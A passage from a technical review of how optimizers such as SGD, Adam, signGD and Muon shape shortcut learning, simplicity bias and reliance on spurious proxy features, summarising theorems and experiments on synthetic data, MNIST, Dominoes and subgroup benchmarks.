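A cleaner test needs an intended feature that is at least as predictive as the proxy. Shah and colleagues built datasets like this, and their paper is the source of the claim that simple features can keep a model from using complex ones at all.

In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, one coordinate separates the two classes at a single threshold. Each of the other 49 coordinates also determines the class, but the classes alternate along it in five or seven bands, so a network needs several thresholds to use it. To find out which coordinates a trained network relied on, they replaced the values of some coordinates with random ones, regardless of the label, and measured how well the network still ranked examples of one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stayed at 1.00 when they randomized all the banded coordinates,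 but fell to 0.50 when they randomized only the simple one.

The networks could have learned the bands. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the banded ones. With 249 banded coordinates and one simple one, networks still relied only on the simple coordinate. On Dominoes images, four standard image classifiers likewise relied only on the digit, although one of them classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

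In most of these datasets, both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, so the network did not need the complex ones. Shah and colleagues therefore made a version in which the simple coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy while each banded coordinate still allowed 100%. They trained networks of six sizes with SGD, trying 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. The best network of each size still relied only on the simple coordinate and got 94% to 95% of the test examples right. It got at least 98% of the training examples right, so it must have memorized many of those that the simple coordinate misclassified. This is the hardest of their results to explain without some bias in training, because a solution with higher training and test accuracy was available.

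They also proved a version of the claim for a network with one hidden layer and a banded coordinate with three bands. After a number of SGD steps that doesn't grow with the number of coordinates d, the weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded coordinate, which have barely moved from their starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks of this kind.

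### The XOR theorem

Shah and colleagues' theorem covers a short period of training and a proxy that never fails. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a nonlinear network over a longer period of training, on data where the proxy sometimes fails.

Inputs have d coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. This is the XOR function, and neither coordinate predicts the label on its own. The third coordinate is the proxy, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The remaining coordinates are noise. Examples where the proxy equals the label form the majority group, and the others, a share λ of the data, form the minority. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss. SGD draws new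 examples at every step, so the network can't fit the minority examples by memorizing them.

Training goes through three phases. In the first, very short phase, each hidden neuron's weight on the proxy takes on the same sign as the neuron's output weight. If the signs differ at the start, the proxy weight shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign.

Once the signs agree, the two weights reinforce each other, as a and b did in the linear network, and the proxy weight grows exponentially. The part of the neuron that responds to the XOR feature can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the proxy has a head start of roughly a factor of √d. This is because a neuron learns about XOR only from inputs where the first two coordinates determine whether it is active, and these are rare when there are many noise coordinates. By the end of this second phase, the network already follows the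 proxy on almost every input, even though nothing is slowing the growth of the XOR feature yet.

The third phase takes up most of the training, and here something like starvation sets in. Scores settle around +γ in the majority group and around −γ in the minority group, where γ grows with the square of the proxy weights. Majority examples now have small gradients, and the growth of the XOR feature slows by a factor that shrinks roughly like e^(−γ). Minority examples still have large gradients, but there are too few of them to matter. The proxy weights keep growing, more and more slowly, at a rate proportional to

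1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

The theorem states that after about (log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, majority accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy is at most d^(−C), for a large constant C. With larger starting weights, this takes slightly fewer steps. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. By the end of these steps, SGD has processed roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no proxy. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

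It also requires the minority share λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. This is a strong condition, because the minority share goes to zero in the limit, whereas in a real dataset it is fixed (5% of the birds in Waterbirds, for instance). The proof needs the condition only in the third phase, to guarantee that the proxy weights keep growing. By the formula above, they stop growing once γ reaches γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), where the many small gradients of the majority balance the few large ones of the minority. With a fixed λ, training reaches this point, and the XOR feature can then catch up.

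LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that it does. For an idealized single neuron, they calculate that the XOR feature overtakes the proxy after a time of about

log(√γ* / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where w₀ is the size of the XOR feature when the proxy stops growing, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.001, this is about 18 for a minority share of 10%, 84 for 1% and 571 for 0.1%. In their simulations of full networks with 100 coordinates, several neurons picked up the XOR feature after about 500 steps when λ was large enough, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept the proxy. For a fixed minority share, then, SGD's preference for the proxy may amount to a long delay, which still matters if training stops before it is over.

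### Shortcuts from large margins

A delay doesn't explain why some networks rely on a proxy even when their training loss is nearly zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to the tendency of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss (for two classes, the logistic loss), to favour large margins. They study tasks in which the intended feature determines the label exactly, so a classifier could ignore the proxy without losing accuracy.

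In Puli and colleagues' linear example, the intended coordinate equals the label. The proxy is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples. Another 298 coordinates are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples until the loss was around 10⁻⁹ and it classified every training example correctly. On test data where the proxy had the wrong sign 90% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

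In the earlier worked examples, a single exception was enough to remove the proxy's influence from the largest-margin classifier. Here the classifier can still use the proxy, because each exception has its own pattern of noise that the classifier can memorize. Putting weight along that pattern raises the exception's score in proportion to the number of noise coordinates d, but changes the scores of other examples only by about √d. The proxy is large, so it needs only a small weight. Together, the proxy and the memorized noise can give every example a score of at least 1 with a shorter weight vector than the intended feature would need, which means a larger L2 margin. With ten exceptions among 1,000 examples, 3,000 noise coordinates and a proxy of size 10, the squared length can be well under 0.1, compared with 1 for the intended feature alone.

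Puli and colleagues prove a precise version of this under three conditions: fewer than a tenth of the training examples are exceptions, d is large enough compared with their number, and the proxy's scale is large enough. Then, with high probability, the largest-margin classifier gives the proxy more influence than the intended feature and gets at most half of new exceptions right. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, so the problem isn't limited to very large models.

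They argue that simplicity bias can't account for this case, since both features are linear and therefore equally simple. They also show that an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theory fails on this dataset, although spectral decoupling still works there. They think it works because it keeps the scores of different examples close together. A classifier that relies on the proxy gives higher scores to the examples on which the proxy is right, so a loss that pulls all scores toward the same value discourages reliance on the proxy. They prove that when there are fewer weights than examples, the only linear classifier that gives all training examples equal scores uses the intended feature alone.

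The disagreement is partly about which stage of training to explain. Sequential learning and starvation describe how a network comes to rely on the proxy, and the margin argument describes why it can keep doing so after it has fitted the exceptions.

Four losses built on this idea all raised worst-group accuracy on real data. On Waterbirds it rose from 70.8% with the ordinary loss to between 75.9% and 80.5%, and on CelebA and CivilComments it rose by roughly 7 to 10 points. Each result is an average of only two runs, and the CelebA baseline varied a lot between runs.

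### How much of this is specific to gradient descent

These results alone don't show that another optimizer would do better. Puli and colleagues used Adam for all their runs on real data, so the reliance on proxies they reduced arose under Adam. Their theorem concerns the L2 margin, which GD maximizes, and doesn't cover the L∞ margin that Adam favours in linear models. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze only SGD. Changing the optimizer made no difference where researchers tried it. Shah and colleagues found the same complete reliance on the simple coordinate with Adam and RMSProp, and Pezeshki and colleagues couldn't restore the curved boundary between the crescents with Adam.

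Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem is a result about the loss rather than the optimizer. In the nearly linear networks it covers, the logistic loss with weight decay has a single minimum, so every optimizer that fully minimizes it reaches the same solution, in which the weaker feature is starved.

The order of learning depends more directly on the update rule. In the example with competing features, GD gave the proxy about 63 times the influence of the intended feature. Under signGD, the two responses would stay equal, and the proxy would have only twice the influence because its values are twice as large. The network would still give the wrong answer whenever the proxy flipped.

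## The view that Adam resists shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues make the most detailed case for Adam. They prove that signGD and gradient descent learn different boundaries on a simple dataset, and report that Adam does better than SGD on seven datasets that contain a proxy.

### Three clusters and a bent boundary

The theorems concern points in a plane. The negative class forms one round cluster on the horizontal axis, to the left of the origin. The positive class forms two clusters to the right, one above the axis and one below. In one simulation the centres are at (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction.

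All three centres are equally far from the origin. Points halfway between the negative centre and the upper positive one lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, and for the lower one the line is 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. The best classifier therefore predicts the positive class roughly when

2x₁ + |x₂| > 0,

and its boundary bends at the origin. A classifier that looked only at the horizontal coordinate would have the straight boundary x₁ = 0. It would get most points right but would misclassify a point like (−0.1, 0.4), which is closer to the upper positive cluster than to the negative one. The horizontal coordinate is the simple feature here, since one threshold is enough to use it. The vertical one is more complex, because both high and low values suggest the positive class.

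The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without bias terms. Training changes only the weights from the inputs to the neurons, while each neuron's output weight stays fixed at +1 or −1, chosen at random. A neuron's input weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and the neuron responds to inputs on the side the arrow points to.

With infinitely small gradient descent steps, every arrow turns until it is horizontal. Neurons with a positive output weight point right and the others point left. Their sum is proportional to x₁, which gives the straight boundary.

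Under signGD, the arrows settle in three directions. Neurons with a negative output weight still point left. Those with a positive one end up 45° above the axis if they started above it, and 45° below if they started below. In a very wide network, half the neurons point left and a quarter point each of the other two ways. For a point left of the origin with x₂ > −x₁, the score is then proportional to

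¼(x₁ + x₂) − ½(−x₁) = ¼(3x₁ + x₂),

so the network predicts the positive class when 3x₁ + |x₂| > 0. This is not quite the best boundary, but it bends the right way. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that it makes fewer errors than the straight one if the clusters are far enough apart. The signGD proof covers clusters that overlap more than those in the simulation, but Adam's neurons took the same three directions there.

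### Why taking signs makes a difference

A neuron that has a positive output weight and points 10° above the axis responds to most of the data in both positive clusters. Both clusters pull it to the right, but the upper one also pulls it up and the lower one pulls it down. Because the neuron points above the axis, it responds to a little more of the upper cluster's data, so the upward pull is slightly stronger. With the cluster positions above, the paper's gradient formula gives a rightward pull about 31 times as strong as the net upward pull.

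A gradient descent step on this neuron points only about 1.8° above the axis. Each step turns the neuron closer to horizontal, which weakens the upward pull further. SignGD uses only the signs of the two pulls, not their sizes, so it moves the neuron up as far as it moves it right, and the neuron turns toward 45°. As it turns, it responds to fewer points in the lower cluster, and the upward pull gets stronger.

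For neurons with a negative output weight, the vertical pull is back toward the axis. SignGD overshoots the axis, so the sign flips and the next step undoes the last vertical move. These neurons zigzag to the left and end up horizontal.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs use population gradients (exact averages over infinitely many examples) and a linear loss, −y f(x), where f(x) is the network's output. Under this loss, every example has equal weight in the gradient however well the network already classifies it, so gradient starvation can't happen. The output layer is fixed, so strong features don't get the extra head start that comes from training two layers together. The theorems therefore describe a separate mechanism from those in the previous section, and real training may involve all of them.

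Vasudeva and colleagues followed the neurons through training instead of using the margin theorems because, they say, results about KKT points can't be used to distinguish the two optimizers on a version of the dataset with separable classes. Both the straight and the bent boundary are KKT points there, whether one measures the margin by the L2 or the L∞ norm.

The main theorem is about signGD, so the paper also analyses Adam with β₁ and β₂ both close to 1. To keep this analysis tractable, it reduces each cluster to a single point and makes the network infinitely wide. With the centres above, about 30% of the neurons end up tilted away from the horizontal under both signGD and Adam, compared with about 15% under gradient descent, so momentum doesn't remove the effect in this case. But gradient descent no longer learns an entirely straight boundary either, so the contrast is weaker than with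 spread-out clusters.

The bend also appeared when they trained on 5,000 sampled points with the logistic loss. Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, and in other runs on finite samples the gap was between 0.2 and 0.62 points. With minibatches of 50, Adam's boundary was less bent than with full batches, but still more bent than SGD's. This fits the result in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that small batches can move Adam toward gradient descent's solution.

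The three clusters contain no proxy. Both coordinates are as useful in testing as in training, and the theorems show that signGD uses one that gradient descent ignores. As in the earlier worked examples, using the extra coordinate could help or hurt, depending on the proxy. Vasudeva and colleagues accept this, saying that they do not recommend one optimizer over the other in general and that simpler features may be preferable for some problems, especially when the test data resemble the training data.

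### Rotating the data

Rotating the coordinates can change what signGD learns, as the example with ten faint proxies illustrated. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, tested this on the three clusters by rotating the data by π/32, or about 5.6°. Gradient descent learned the same straight boundary as before, rotated by the same angle. Adam and signGD also learned a straight boundary, but it was worse than gradient descent's.

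The gradient formula explains why such a small rotation is enough. With the cluster positions that DePavia and colleagues used, the pull on even a neuron 45° above the data's axis points only about 3° above the axis, and the pull on a neuron 45° below points about 3° below. After the rotation, both pulls point to the right and slightly up. SignGD then moves both neurons in the direction (1, 1), so the network can't bend its boundary.

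They proved that for any rotation other than a multiple of 90°, some version of the three clusters makes signGD learn the straight boundary x₁ = −x₂. This boundary doesn't change with the angle, so it usually fits the data poorly. For the proof to hold, the clusters must be better separated as the angle gets smaller. But in their simulations, the boundary was straight at 5.6° even though the clusters weren't separated enough to meet this condition. It stayed straight when they added bias terms and trained the output layer.

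They could also restore the bend by estimating from sampled gradients which directions in weight space matter most and running Adam in those coordinates. The boundary then bends at every angle, but only when the stability constant ε is about 3 instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. They conclude that Adam's richer boundaries are "by no means generic".

This is a serious problem for the theory, since the features in a real dataset may not line up with the inputs or with individual neurons. It matters less for the experiments on images and text, which don't depend on the theorem.

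### Experiments with an easy proxy

In the experiment closest to the theory, Vasudeva and colleagues shrank MNIST images to 14 × 14 pixels and put a 2 × 2 coloured patch in the top left corner. The patch was red for zeros, which formed one class, and green for ones and twos, which formed the other. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons using either SGD or Adam until its loss fell to 0.005, then tested it with the colours swapped. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. A network that followed the colour alone would have scored close to zero, so even the SGD network mostly used the digits. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. The paper reports one learning rate for each optimizer and no spread between runs.

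The Dominoes images are a harder test because cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart than 0s and 1s. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two standard image classifiers, from random weights with five seeds each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Digit matches label | Optimizer | As trained | Digit blacked out | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
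| ResNet-18 | 95% | SGD | 0.81 | 1.66 | 71.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | Adam | 14.17 | 20.63 | 84.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | SGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 60.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | Adam | 0.20 | 0.41 | 71.37 |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | SGD | 0.24 | 0.00 | 59.25 |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | Adam | 9.60 | 18.31 | 82.68 |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | SGD | 0.16 | 0.00 | 47.60 |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | Adam | 0.08 | 3.32 | 69.11 |

Adam's worst-group accuracy of 14.17% is far better than 0.81%, but still far below chance. When the digit matches the label 99% of the time, both optimizers score almost zero. This agrees with Shah and colleagues, whose networks relied entirely on the simple feature even with Adam.

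Adam's advantage is more consistent in the last column, where the Adam networks were better by 11 to 23 points in all four comparisons after retraining on balanced data. They had apparently learned more about the vehicles, but their output layers made little use of it before retraining. Adam's advantage here is therefore mainly in what the network represents, which matters to someone who has balanced data and plans to retrain the output layer, but much less to someone who uses the network as it is. There is no figure for an untrained network to compare these results with.

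Tuning is a weakness of this comparison. Vasudeva and colleagues list one starting learning rate for each optimizer, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and do not describe a search for better values. In the MNIST experiment they used a rate 100 times higher for SGD, 0.1, although on a very different network.

They did search over learning rates in an experiment with artificial data. Each input consists of 50 values that are +1 or −1. The label depends on eight of them, and is +1 when

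x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈ ≥ 0.

Another value is the proxy, which matches the label 90% of the time, and the other 41 are noise. The researchers trained a small three-layer network on 10,000 examples and compared SGD and Adam at similar training loss. To measure what the network represented, they refitted its last layer to predict the core function and computed the correlation between its predictions and the function's actual values, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. For the proxy, it was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Test accuracy was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam.

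These figures come from the initialization with the largest gap. For the three others in the appendix, SGD's decoded core correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 and Adam's was between 0.84 and 0.89. Adam was ahead in all three, but by 0.08 to 0.14 instead of 0.36. When nine values determined the label instead of eight, the gap was large again, with a correlation of 0.23 for SGD and 0.70 for Adam.

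On this dataset, Adam recovers from the shortcut more than it avoids it. The training curves show that networks trained with either optimizer learned the proxy early. Those trained with SGD then learned some of the core function while keeping the proxy, whereas those trained with Adam soon lost most of the proxy and learned the core function instead. A network stopped early could therefore rely on the proxy under either optimizer.

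### The subgroup benchmarks

The remaining experiments use the four standard benchmarks, with a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained language model, BERT, for text. Vasudeva and colleagues ran them twice. In the main comparison, they used batches of 512 or 1,024 examples and searched over learning rate, momentum and weight decay for both optimizers. In the other, they used batches of 128 for images and 32 for text, with a much narrower search. The table gives the mean and spread of worst-group accuracy, in per cent, across four or five runs.

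| Dataset | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4 ± 3.3 | 76.0 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 1.8 | 77.2 ± 8.2 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 2.3 | 71.2 ± 2.7 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 66.3 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Adam has the higher mean in all eight comparisons, which is unlikely to be pure chance, but several of the gaps are small. On Waterbirds the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. On CelebA it is almost 10 points with large batches, where Adam's runs varied a lot, and less than 1 point with small batches.

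The biggest gap, 26 points on CivilComments with small batches, probably has little to do with proxies. SGD's average accuracy in that comparison was only 73.0%, against 86.7% in the better-tuned one, so it seems to have trained badly in general. SGD was run with only one learning rate on the text datasets. In the better-tuned comparison the gap is 3.4 points, but batch size also changed, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

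Two details of the main comparison limit how far it applies to ordinary training. First, each optimizer's settings and stopping point were chosen for the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This fairly compares the best each optimizer can do, but it requires knowing the groups, so someone who doesn't know about the proxy can't do it. Second, the best values of Adam's β₁ and β₂ were 0.5 or 10⁻⁸, far below the defaults. Such low values make Adam behave more like signGD, which fits the theory well, but the winning optimizer wasn't quite the Adam that most people use. In the small-batch runs, which used the default values, Adam's advantage on the image datasets was at most 1.5 points.

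Adam's better worst-group accuracy sometimes came with lower average accuracy. With large batches, Adam's average accuracy was below SGD's on CelebA (90.9% against 93.7%) and CivilComments (85.7% against 86.7%).

### Comparisons by other researchers

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports the opposite result from an earlier and broader comparison. After an extensive search over training settings, it compared models that did equally well on data like their training data. The models trained with non-adaptive methods did better on changed data in 11 of 12 tasks. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Vasudeva and colleagues selected each model by its performance on its worst group, while this comparison matched models on ordinary accuracy. Changed data can also be hard for reasons other than a proxy. Still, the 2022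 result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Adam's features are more robust.

The closest follow-up from 2026, Zhang and Liu's *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, has mixed results. They compared Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum on artificial tasks, using a network with one hidden layer. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and reported results on three further seeds. In one task, the label is the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single strong proxy matches it about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing. Adam should help here, because the proxy is strong and the intended evidence is spread across many weak signals. It beat SGD by only 0.28 points overall, and not on every seed. Where the proxy and the label disagreed, accuracy was 35.7% with SGD and 38.3% with Adam. Both optimizers could learn to use the weak signals, since both reached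 about 80% accuracy when the proxy was absent from training.

In another of their tasks, the label is the product of two signs, and which two signs count varies between examples. A weaker proxy matches the label about 65% of the time in training. When the proxy and the label disagreed, SGD got 81.7% right and Adam 72.3%. Adam was also about 8 points worse when they agreed, so it seems to have learned the intended rule less well, not just followed the proxy more. Reversing the proxy changed 8.5% of SGD's predictions and 10.3% of Adam's. Dragutinović and colleagues likewise found that SGD could beat Adam on their MNIST images with an added pixel.

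Zhang and Liu also note that in the artificial task where Adam did so well, the sum that determines the label begins with x₁ alone, so a network can learn that simple term first and add the more complex ones later. They also tried a task with no such starting point and no proxy, in which the label is the product of k signs and no smaller set of those signs helps predict it. Both optimizers did well up to k = 8, but at k = 10 SGD reached 84.8% and Adam 78.1%, and at k = 11 SGD reached 63.4% and Adam 55.8%. Adam's advantage in learning complex features may therefore depend on whether those features have simpler parts that a network can learn first.

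## The view that removing simplicity bias can make proxies worse

The case for Adam is strongest when the proxy is the feature that gradient descent learns first. Dragutinović and colleagues consider the case where the proxy is the weaker feature. They argue that learning features in order of strength then protects a network from learning the proxy, and that Muon trains faster but without this protection.

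### Learning all features at the same rate

In the two-layer linear network described earlier, the response to a feature is s = ab. GD changes a and b at the rates b(L − s) and a(L − s). In a network with several features, these rates are the singular values of the two layers' updates. Spectral descent sets them all to one, so a and b both grow at rate 1 until s reaches L. If the two weights start out equal, s = a² grows at the rate 2a = 2√s. Absorbing the factor of 2 into the unit of time, as before, gives

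ds/dt = √s as long as s < L.

The solution is √s = √s₀ + t/2, and the response reaches half its final size at

t = 2(√(L/2) − √s₀).

Under spectral descent, with a proxy of strength 2, an intended feature of strength 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the halfway points are about 1.9 for the proxy and 1.4 for the intended feature. Under GD they were 3.8 and 6.9. The order can be compared between optimizers, but the times can't, because each optimizer has its own learning rate. Under spectral descent, the two responses are identical until t ≈ 1.9, when the intended feature is fully learned and the proxy is half learned. The intended feature finishes first because it has a smaller value to reach. Lowering the starting value to one millionth barely changes the halfway points under spectral descent (2.0 and 1.4), whereas under GD it moved them to 7.3 and 13.8.

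Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025). *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* presents equal learning as an advantage, and Dragutinović and colleagues accept its mathematics but disagree about the consequences. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal scale, very small initial weights, and weight matrices already aligned with the features. GD produces this alignment by itself when the initial weights are small. In a related analysis of attention, Dragutinović and colleagues note that spectral descent does not, although features still grew together in their simulations without the alignment assumption.

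That analysis concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. In a simplified layer without the usual softmax function, GD learns one head at a time, while spectral descent learns all of them together. Adam is harder to analyse, but in a linear network where each feature has its own pair of weights, signGD follows the same equation as spectral descent, so Adam may lose GD's ordering too. However, *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that noise from small batches restores the ordering for Muon.

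### A faint pixel and a bright one

The theorem doesn't cover a proxy that competes with the intended feature. In a linear network, a digit's shape and its added pixel would be parts of the same components, because both predict the same output. GD and spectral descent would also end at the same solution. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore tested the idea on their MNIST images with an added pixel, using the full version of Muon and a small convolutional network. After searching for a good learning rate for each optimizer, they trained the network for ten passes through the data in batches of 64, tracking accuracy throughout on the test images described earlier.

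With SGD, accuracy without the pixel stayed close to ordinary test accuracy until it peaked, and the two diverged only after that. With Muon, they diverged before the peak, so the network was already relying partly on the pixel when its accuracy without the pixel was highest. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network's predictions matched the digit more often, while the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. The SGD network's predictions still matched the digit more often after 100 passes.

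A linear readout of the last hidden layer recovered both the digit and the pixel throughout training with either optimizer. The networks therefore represented both features but differed in which one determined their output. On the Dominoes images, by contrast, Adam's advantage was mainly in what the network represented.

To connect these curves to the theory, the researchers converted each feature's assumed strength sᵢ(t) into a share of the network's answers:

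pᵢ = sᵢ · min(1 / max sᵢ, 1 / (s₁ + s₂)),

where max sᵢ is the largest value that sᵢ reaches. The second term makes the features compete, so that their shares never add up to more than 1. The resulting curves look much like the measured ones. But to match the end of training, the digit has to be the stronger feature under SGD and the pixel the stronger one under Muon, and nothing in the linear theory predicts this. The theory explains the order of learning better than it explains the final difference.

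The most important result is that the better optimizer depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel got brighter. The crossover comes above the default intensity of 1, where SGD was still ahead. Even a fully bright pixel is a weak feature, since it is one of 784 in the image and a digit covers many. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute the reversal to SGD concentrating on whichever feature is dominant, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright enough, while Muon learns both in either case. Learning both therefore hurts accuracy relative to SGD unless the pixel is bright enough to dominate.

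Adam also did worse than SGD at the default brightness. In a variation, only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel. All three optimizers then reached almost perfect peak accuracy on images without it, so the researchers compared them on images with the wrong pixel instead. SGD was again the best of the three when the pixel was faint, and a bright pixel lowered its accuracy more than Adam's or Muon's.

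This dependence on strength may explain why Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite in their own MNIST experiment, where Adam did better than SGD. Their coloured patch filled four of 196 pixels, which is 16 times the share that a single pixel fills in a full-sized image. The architectures and training settings also differed, so the comparison isn't controlled. The brightness experiment also has a weakness, because finding the moment of peak accuracy requires images without the proxy, which someone who doesn't know about the proxy won't have.

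### Separate rules instead of a shared one

Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for cases in which a network can fit its training data either with one general rule or with many separate ones. Their routing task, adapted from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, is a toy model of a network that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. It has seven input sources and seven output domains. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four vectors, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed output vector, whatever the source. Each source has its own encoder and each domain its own decoder, but they all share a hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights. Every layer is linear.

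The network was trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairings of source and domain. Source 1 appeared only with domains 1 and 2, source 2 only with domains 2 and 3, and so on around the circle. Training with SGD produced a network that also gave the right output for the other 35 pairings, while training with spectral descent produced one that fitted the 14 training pairings just as well but failed on unseen ones. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs, while the other network's hidden layer used many more directions.

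The explanation is again speed. A hidden-layer direction that serves many pairings receives gradient from all of them, so under GD it grows faster than one that serves a single pairing. The shared directions solve the task before the narrower ones can catch up. Spectral descent gives every direction an update of the same size, so the shared directions no longer grow faster.

The cycle task tests something similar in a small transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. The network receives sequences of numbers from 1 to 8 that advance by a constant skip, wrapping around at the end, and predicts the next number. With a skip of −2, a sequence might run 3, 1, 7, 5, 3. The researchers trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on −2. The SGD network predicted these new sequences almost as well as those with a skip of 2, while the Muon network did poorly. The SGD network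 relied mostly on one head per layer, and the Muon network used both heads more equally.

The result also held with three or four heads, and when the researchers left out −1 instead of −2. Adam and AdamW seemed to fail as well. Neither more weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. But an AdamW network learned the missing skip when the researchers unfroze its weights one head at a time, although this depended heavily on the learning rate. That supports the idea that the order of learning matters, since the optimizer and the data were the same as in the failed run.

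SGD's advantage on this task depends on the setup. The original network used a squared-error loss and had no layer normalization (a step that rescales activations) and no feedforward layers between the attention layers. When the researchers switched to cross-entropy, added layer normalization or added feedforward layers, the SGD network didn't learn the missing skip either. Ordinary language models have all three of these features. The SGD network also had trouble when the heads were smaller. Muon failed even with a single head per layer, so spreading related skips over several heads can't fully explain its failure.

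Neither task has a proxy feature, but both are relevant because the training data again fit more than one solution, and the designer intended only the shared rule. A network that stores each pairing separately has learned a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. It gets the new cases wrong, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal would competently follow some other rule in them. The tasks are therefore evidence about whether an optimizer finds general rules, and only indirectly about whether it prefers proxies.

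Even a network that succeeds on the missing skip may not represent skips at all. Each sequence repeats after at most eight steps, so the network could continue it by copying the number from one cycle earlier, which would work for every skip, including −2.

These experiments are all tiny, each taking minutes on one graphics card. Dragutinović and colleagues say the experiments don't show what Muon does at larger scale. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable, so switching back to it isn't currently an option for large language models.

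### Faint signals in ordinary images

Evidence that adaptive methods pick up faint signals is older than Muon. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. They tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. The three optimizers gave similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but the SGD models were clearly more accurate on images with added random noise or small changes designed to cause errors.

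Ma and colleagues trace this to parts of the image that hardly matter for classification. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). When the researchers deleted more than half of these patterns from the training images, choosing either the faintest or the finest, accuracy on the original test images barely fell. The training objective therefore barely constrains how a network responds to those patterns.

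They then divided the frequencies into ten bands and added noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy about equally for all three optimizers. As the noise moved to higher bands, it soon stopped affecting the SGD models but could still considerably reduce the accuracy of the adaptive ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the adaptive models were especially sensitive to noise in the middle and upper-middle bands.

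A small example with invented numbers shows how keeping only the signs of the gradient can cause this. Suppose every input is a multiple of (2, 1), so the data never vary along the direction (1, −2), and the input (2, 1) should get a score of 5. Starting from zero weights, GD moves along (2, 1) and stops at w = (2, 1), while signGD moves along (1, 1) and stops at about (1.67, 1.67). Both fit the data perfectly. But if noise adds (1, −2) to an input, GD's score stays the same and signGD's falls by 1.67.

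Ma and colleagues prove that when a linear model already fits the data perfectly, the worst expected loss from input changes of length up to ε is ½ε²‖w‖², where w is the weight vector. Among such models, the one with the shortest weight vector is therefore the most robust. In the example, the squared length of w is 5 for GD and about 5.6 for signGD. They also found that networks trained with Adam and RMSProp often had larger Lipschitz constants, so a small change in the input can change the output more.

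These patterns are not quite proxies, because a network doesn't need them to predict the label and the failure appears only when noise disturbs them. The result still fits the earlier example of ten faint proxies, where signGD gave too much weight to signals that GD mostly ignored. It is weaker evidence about a single strong proxy, such as the background in Waterbirds.

### A broad comparison under changed conditions

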